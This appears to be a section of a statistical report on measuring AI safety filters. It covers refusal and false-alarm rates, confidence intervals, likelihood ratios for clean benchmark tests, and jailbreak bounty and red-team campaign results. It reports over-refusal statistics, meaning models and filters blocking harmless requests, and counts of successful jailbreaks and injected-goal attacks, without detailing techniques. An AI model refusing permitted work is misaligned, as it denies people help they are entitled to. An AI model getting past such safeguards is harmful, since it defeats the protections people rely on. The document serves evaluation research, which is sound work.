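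Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran a newer version of the classifier on production traffic for a month without letting it block any queries. It would have refused 0.05% of them. They don't report the number of queries, but a month of traffic probably leaves little sampling error. The paper describes the 0.05% as a share of all production queries, so it includes correct refusals, and false alarms make up at most 0.05% of traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* instead calls it a refusal rate on harmless queries.

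The same announcement describes the new rate as an 87% drop from the original system, but that compares a refusal rate with the earlier 0.38-point increase in refusals. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their implementation of the older design, it refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the drop from that rate is about 32%. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

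A refusal rate alone gives little information about how many harmful requests a filter misses, since a filter that passes everything has a refusal rate of zero. If the prevalence of harmful requests is also known, the refusal rate sets a minimum miss rate. In the running example, 0.1% of requests are harmful, so a filter that blocks only 0.05% of traffic must miss at least half of them. Requests for help with weapons of mass destruction may be much rarer than 0.1% of traffic, so this example is not evidence that Anthropic's filter misses half of them.

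These rates can also go out of date quickly. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test of how often Claude Fable 5's filter blocks harmless exam questions, warns that the filter can change even if the model does not. A provider can also update the model but keep the same filter. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies filters that read a model's activations and keep a fixed threshold. It counts a filter as damaged if a model update at least doubles its false-alarm rate or cuts it by at least half. The 2026 Constitutional Classifiers include a component that reads activations, so a provider should remeasure their false-alarm rate after each model update.

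### Tests on prepared prompts

For the 2025 version, Anthropic also generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts. The share that succeeded fell from 86% without the filter to 4.4% with it. If the prompts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 4.4% rate is 4.0% to 4.8%. The interval is narrow because the test was large, but it applies only to prompts generated the same way.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a filter with two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model decides which answers to block. OpenAI tested the filter on borderline or plausibly dangerous cases from production traffic, conversations supplied by its investigators, and synthetic examples, all checked by experts. Such a test is useful for comparing versions of the filter, but to estimate the miss rate on real traffic from its results,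 OpenAI would need to know how much more common each kind of case is in the test than in deployment.

The card comes closest to the question of severity in a biology test of the model's own refusals, without the filter:

| Biology requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severe: unsafe answers | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Dual-use: unsafe answers | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| Benign: unnecessary refusals | 1.1% | 2.2% |

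Dual-use requests have both legitimate and harmful applications. The table separates severe failures from milder ones but assigns no cost to either. If the two kinds of request were equally common, severe failures would account for most of Astra's expected cost if each cost more than 15 times as much as a dual-use failure. The table also omits the number of prompts. The 0.2% failure rate has a 95% upper bound of 0.9% if it comes from one failure in 500 prompts, or 0.3% if it comes from ten in 5,000.

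SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. According to OpenAI, the system missed 17.1% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, down from 33.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its false-alarm rate on benign requests was 4.7%, up from 1%. If these rates held in the running example's traffic, the newer system would cause about 220 extra false alarms for each extra miss it prevented. That trade is worthwhile if a typical miss costs 1,000, but not if it costs 10. SecureBio had noted in its earlier assessment of Sol that the answers the system gives when it fails to refuse can differ substantially in risk, so the miss rate alone can't show which system is better.

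Comparisons are easier when the false-alarm rates match. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) sets each monitor's threshold so that it flags as many harmless prompts as the model refuses. At that rate, monitors that read the model's activations do no better than the model's own refusals.

#### Intervals from small tests

Few reports give the counts needed to compute an interval. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) is an exception, reporting that its filter missed 6 of 397 violations and blocked 1 of 238 benign requests. The observed miss rate is 1.5%, with a 95% upper bound of 3.0%. The observed false-alarm rate is 0.4%, with a 95% upper bound of 2.0%. With the running example's traffic, those two false-alarm rates would produce about 4,200 and nearly 20,000 false alarms a day.

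Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested 23 language models as filters for AI agents. Each scored the same 132 instructions, of which 97 were ordinary tasks and 35 were goals that an attacker might inject. When Ray used conformal risk control to set thresholds that would limit the average miss rate to 5%, every filter blocked everything. The sample size alone explains this result. Half of the data was used for calibration, and that half contained at most 18 harmful instructions. With 18 examples, the method can't guarantee a limit below 1/19, or 5.3%, unless the filter blocks everything.

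With a limit of 10%, the filter based on the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of harmful instructions but blocked 78% of harmless ones. With a limit of 20%, it missed 13.8% of harmful instructions, but the upper bound was 26.4%, so the data were insufficient to confirm that it met the limit.

Ray also ran an agent through 949 attack episodes without a filter and with each of two filters. The stricter filter cut successful attacks from 45 to 4. The 95% upper bound on the remaining success rate is about 1% if the episodes are independent. But this filter blocked 78% of the agent's actions, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

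In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the filter and 5 succeeded only with it. When the filter blocks an action, the agent tries something else, and occasionally the new action is the harmful one. A test on a fixed list of requests can't measure this effect, because the filter's decisions don't change what comes next on the list.

None of these evaluations weights misses by the harm they would do, so the intervals above limit miss rates and not expected cost.

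### How far should a clean test move belief?

A clean test is one in which the system never fails. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change a person's mind. She compares two hypotheses. Either the system is unsafe and fails on a share p_u of prompts, or it is acceptable and fails on a smaller share p_s. After n independent prompts without a failure, the likelihood ratio is

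Λ₀ = [ (1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s) ]ⁿ.

The new odds that the system is unsafe are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near zero is strong evidence that the system is acceptable.

Suppose an unsafe system has a failure rate of 0.1% and a safe one has a rate of 0.05%. A test with no failures on 520 prompts, the size of the popular benchmark AdvBench, has a likelihood ratio of 0.77. If the two hypotheses were equally likely before the test, the probability that the system is unsafe falls from 50% to 44%. The test is weak evidence because an unsafe system would pass it 59% of the time. If the rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07 and the probability falls to 7%.

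By the zero-miss formula, 520 clean results limit the failure rate to 0.57% at 95% confidence, regardless of prior beliefs. A likelihood ratio instead measures how strongly the results favor one failure rate over another, so it depends on which two rates are compared. Even if the acceptable system never failed, the ratio for an unsafe rate of 0.1% would be 0.59, so the test would be fairly weak evidence that the system is acceptable rather than unsafe.

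#### The audit of eight benchmarks

Kaur applies these calculations to eight widely used test suites. Seven have at least the 299 prompts that the zero-miss formula requires for a failure rate of 1%. None has the 2,995 it requires for 0.1%, since the largest has 2,100.

Comparing two systems takes more data than evaluating one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each system. The existing suites give a 15% to 59% chance of detecting that drop.

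Kaur's audit assumes the same failure rates for every suite, so the only figure specific to each is its number of prompts. She acknowledges that two of the suites measure something else. XSTest checks whether a model refuses safe prompts, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

#### Bringing in costs

Kaur derives the required likelihood ratio, unsafe to acceptable, from how bad each wrong decision would be. If releasing an unsafe system is L times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the prior odds are even, release has the lower expected loss once the ratio is at most 1/L. With L = 100, distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from 0.5% takes 915 prompts with no failures, and distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05% takes 9,204.

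This is one cost for the whole release decision, so it doesn't distinguish a filter that misses minor requests from one that misses extreme ones. But the same formula can be used within a tier, for example to test whether a filter misses 2% of extreme requests or only 1%. Seeing no extreme miss among 1,000 random harmful requests gives a ratio of 0.99, which is almost no evidence. Blocking all of 203 extreme requests gives a ratio of 0.13.

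#### Can a clean test outweigh a failure?

Critics of benchmarks often assume that one failure tells us more than any number of successes. Kaur shows that the opposite can be true when failures are common. A single failure among n prompts has the likelihood ratio

Λ₁ = (p_u / p_s) · [ (1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s) ]ⁿ⁻¹.

Suppose that an unsafe system fails on 0.2% of prompts and a safe one on 0.1%. In a test of 520 prompts, seeing no failures multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 0.59, while seeing one failure multiplies them by 1.19, so the result with no failures is stronger evidence. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the multipliers are 0.77 and 1.54, and the single failure is stronger evidence. The two results are equally strong when the unsafe system's failure rate is about 0.13% and the safe system's is half that.

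Kaur's headline example is less convincing. For an unsafe failure rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.5%, she calculates that a clean test carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. But both results favour the acceptable system, because one failure in 520 prompts is fewer than expected from either system. An unsafe system would fail about five times and an acceptable one between two and three times. With 520 prompts and an acceptable rate half the unsafe rate, one failure counts against the system but carries less evidence than a clean test only if the unsafe rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

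The comparison also concerns how often a system fails. A separate question is whether it can produce a particular dangerous answer at all. One failure that others can reproduce is nearly conclusive evidence that it can, but a test that finds no failures provides almost no evidence that it can't. Kaur makes this point too. For the extreme tier, a provider may care about both questions.

### Are the prompts independent draws?

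The likelihood ratios assume independent trials, but benchmark prompts often come in families that share a template. Kaur gives the example of families of 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 520 such prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones. A system with a failure rate of 0.1% would then pass 86% of the time instead of 59%.

Kaur considers that substitution a rough approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between families. That model gives 77%. The likelihood ratio for rates of 0.1% and 0.05% rises from 0.77 to 0.88, which removes about half of the already weak evidence. Her main conclusion still holds, because clustering makes clean tests even less informative about rare failures. But if the prompts are related, her estimates of how many are enough for common failures are too low.

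*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) resamples whole families, as *evalci* does, but its confirmation set has only 16 families. Even if a filter made no mistakes on a random sample of that size, the 95% upper bound on the share of families with a mistake would be 17%.

Some reports don't make clear what counts as a trial. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.3% to 3.1%. But the testers drew five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, which could be anywhere from 4 to 20, or 0.2% to 1.2% of the total. In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading AI companies, Kaur found only one result with an exact count of both failures and trials, and none with the information needed to correct for clustering.

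Even independent prompts may come from the wrong distribution. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. On a standard measure of text similarity, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with each other and 0.06 with the real queries, so the benchmarks differ from ordinary use. They may still resemble what attackers send, but she knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to test this.

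### What red-team hours can show

Red teamers are people who try to break a system on purpose. They learn from each attempt, so neither their hours nor their attempts are a random sample of future requests.

In the first test of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours and found none. In a later week-long public demonstration with eight questions, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours. Four of them got through all eight, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be universal.

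If successes arrived at a constant rate, 3,000 hours without one would put an upper limit on the rate of about one per 1,000 hours at 95% confidence. The demonstration suggests that the rate isn't constant, because all four successes came in the last two of seven days. That would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if successes were independent and equally likely on any day. The questions came in order and participants had time to learn, so later hours were probably more likely to produce a success than earlier ones.

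For the newer versions, Cunningham and colleagues count high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that get answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The intervals in the table assume that attempts are independent.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | 95% interval | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
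| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 10 to 32 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 to 32 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 3 to 21 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.1 to 28 | 0 |

The exchange classifier judges the model's answer together with the request. The final version has the lowest rate, but the intervals overlap widely. If the final version were exactly as vulnerable as the older design, a result at least this favourable would occur about 15% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards partway through the series, so the rates are not strictly comparable.

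The uncertainty is larger than this because attempts by one person are closely related. Kaur argues that the independent unit is a whole campaign, started afresh by someone who shares nothing with the other testers. The one vulnerability in the final version took 30 hours to find. If a campaign lasts 30 hours, the 1,736 hours of testing amount to about 58 campaigns, and finding no universal jailbreak puts an upper bound of 5% on the success rate per campaign. The universal jailbreak for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. If a campaign lasts that long, the testing amounts to only about 17 campaigns, and the bound rises to 16%. Both bounds apply only to attackers like the testers.

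#### Separating safe systems from unsafe ones

A red-team test is more informative when its results differ more between unsafe and acceptable systems. Kaur writes q₁ for the chance that a campaign breaks an unsafe system and q₀ for the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. If n independent campaigns all fail, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

With q₁ at 90% and q₀ at 10%, a single failed campaign gives a ratio of 1/9, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts give at failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If q₁ and q₀ are both 90%, a failed campaign gives no evidence. If they are 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns give slightly weaker evidence than the single campaign in the first case. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't show that a test is informative, because the attacks may also work on systems that everyone considers acceptable.

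To estimate q₁, testers need to try their method on systems known to be vulnerable. The three earlier Constitutional Classifiers systems provide a rough check. The bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in two of them. It found none in the third, the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues note that outside experts later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

If q₁ is two-thirds, and q₀ is zero because nobody can find a jailbreak that doesn't exist, the clean result for the final version has a likelihood ratio of one-third. Someone who was 95% sure that a universal jailbreak existed should still be 86% sure after seeing it. With only three systems, q₁ could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 99%. Two-thirds is also probably too high, because two of the systems are known to be vulnerable only because the programme succeeded, and the final version received the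 fewest attempts.

A high prior that a universal jailbreak exists seems reasonable, since OpenAI expects that some probably exist for any model based on deep learning. Its stated aim is to make finding them take a lot of effort. Four outside companies found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, although they could see more of the safeguards' decisions than an ordinary user can. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks, which it then tried to fix. OpenAI reports that part of its automated testing used about 200,000 GPU-hours. This figure measures effort, but it can't be converted into a likelihood ratio without the testing's success rate on systems known to be vulnerable.

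Another of OpenAI's tests is easier to interpret. Automated attackers get a fixed number of attempts, adapt as they go, and win if any attempt succeeds. Repeating the test independently would support a bound like the earlier one for sampled attackers. But OpenAI runs the test on the model without the production filters, so the results don't provide a bound for the deployed system.
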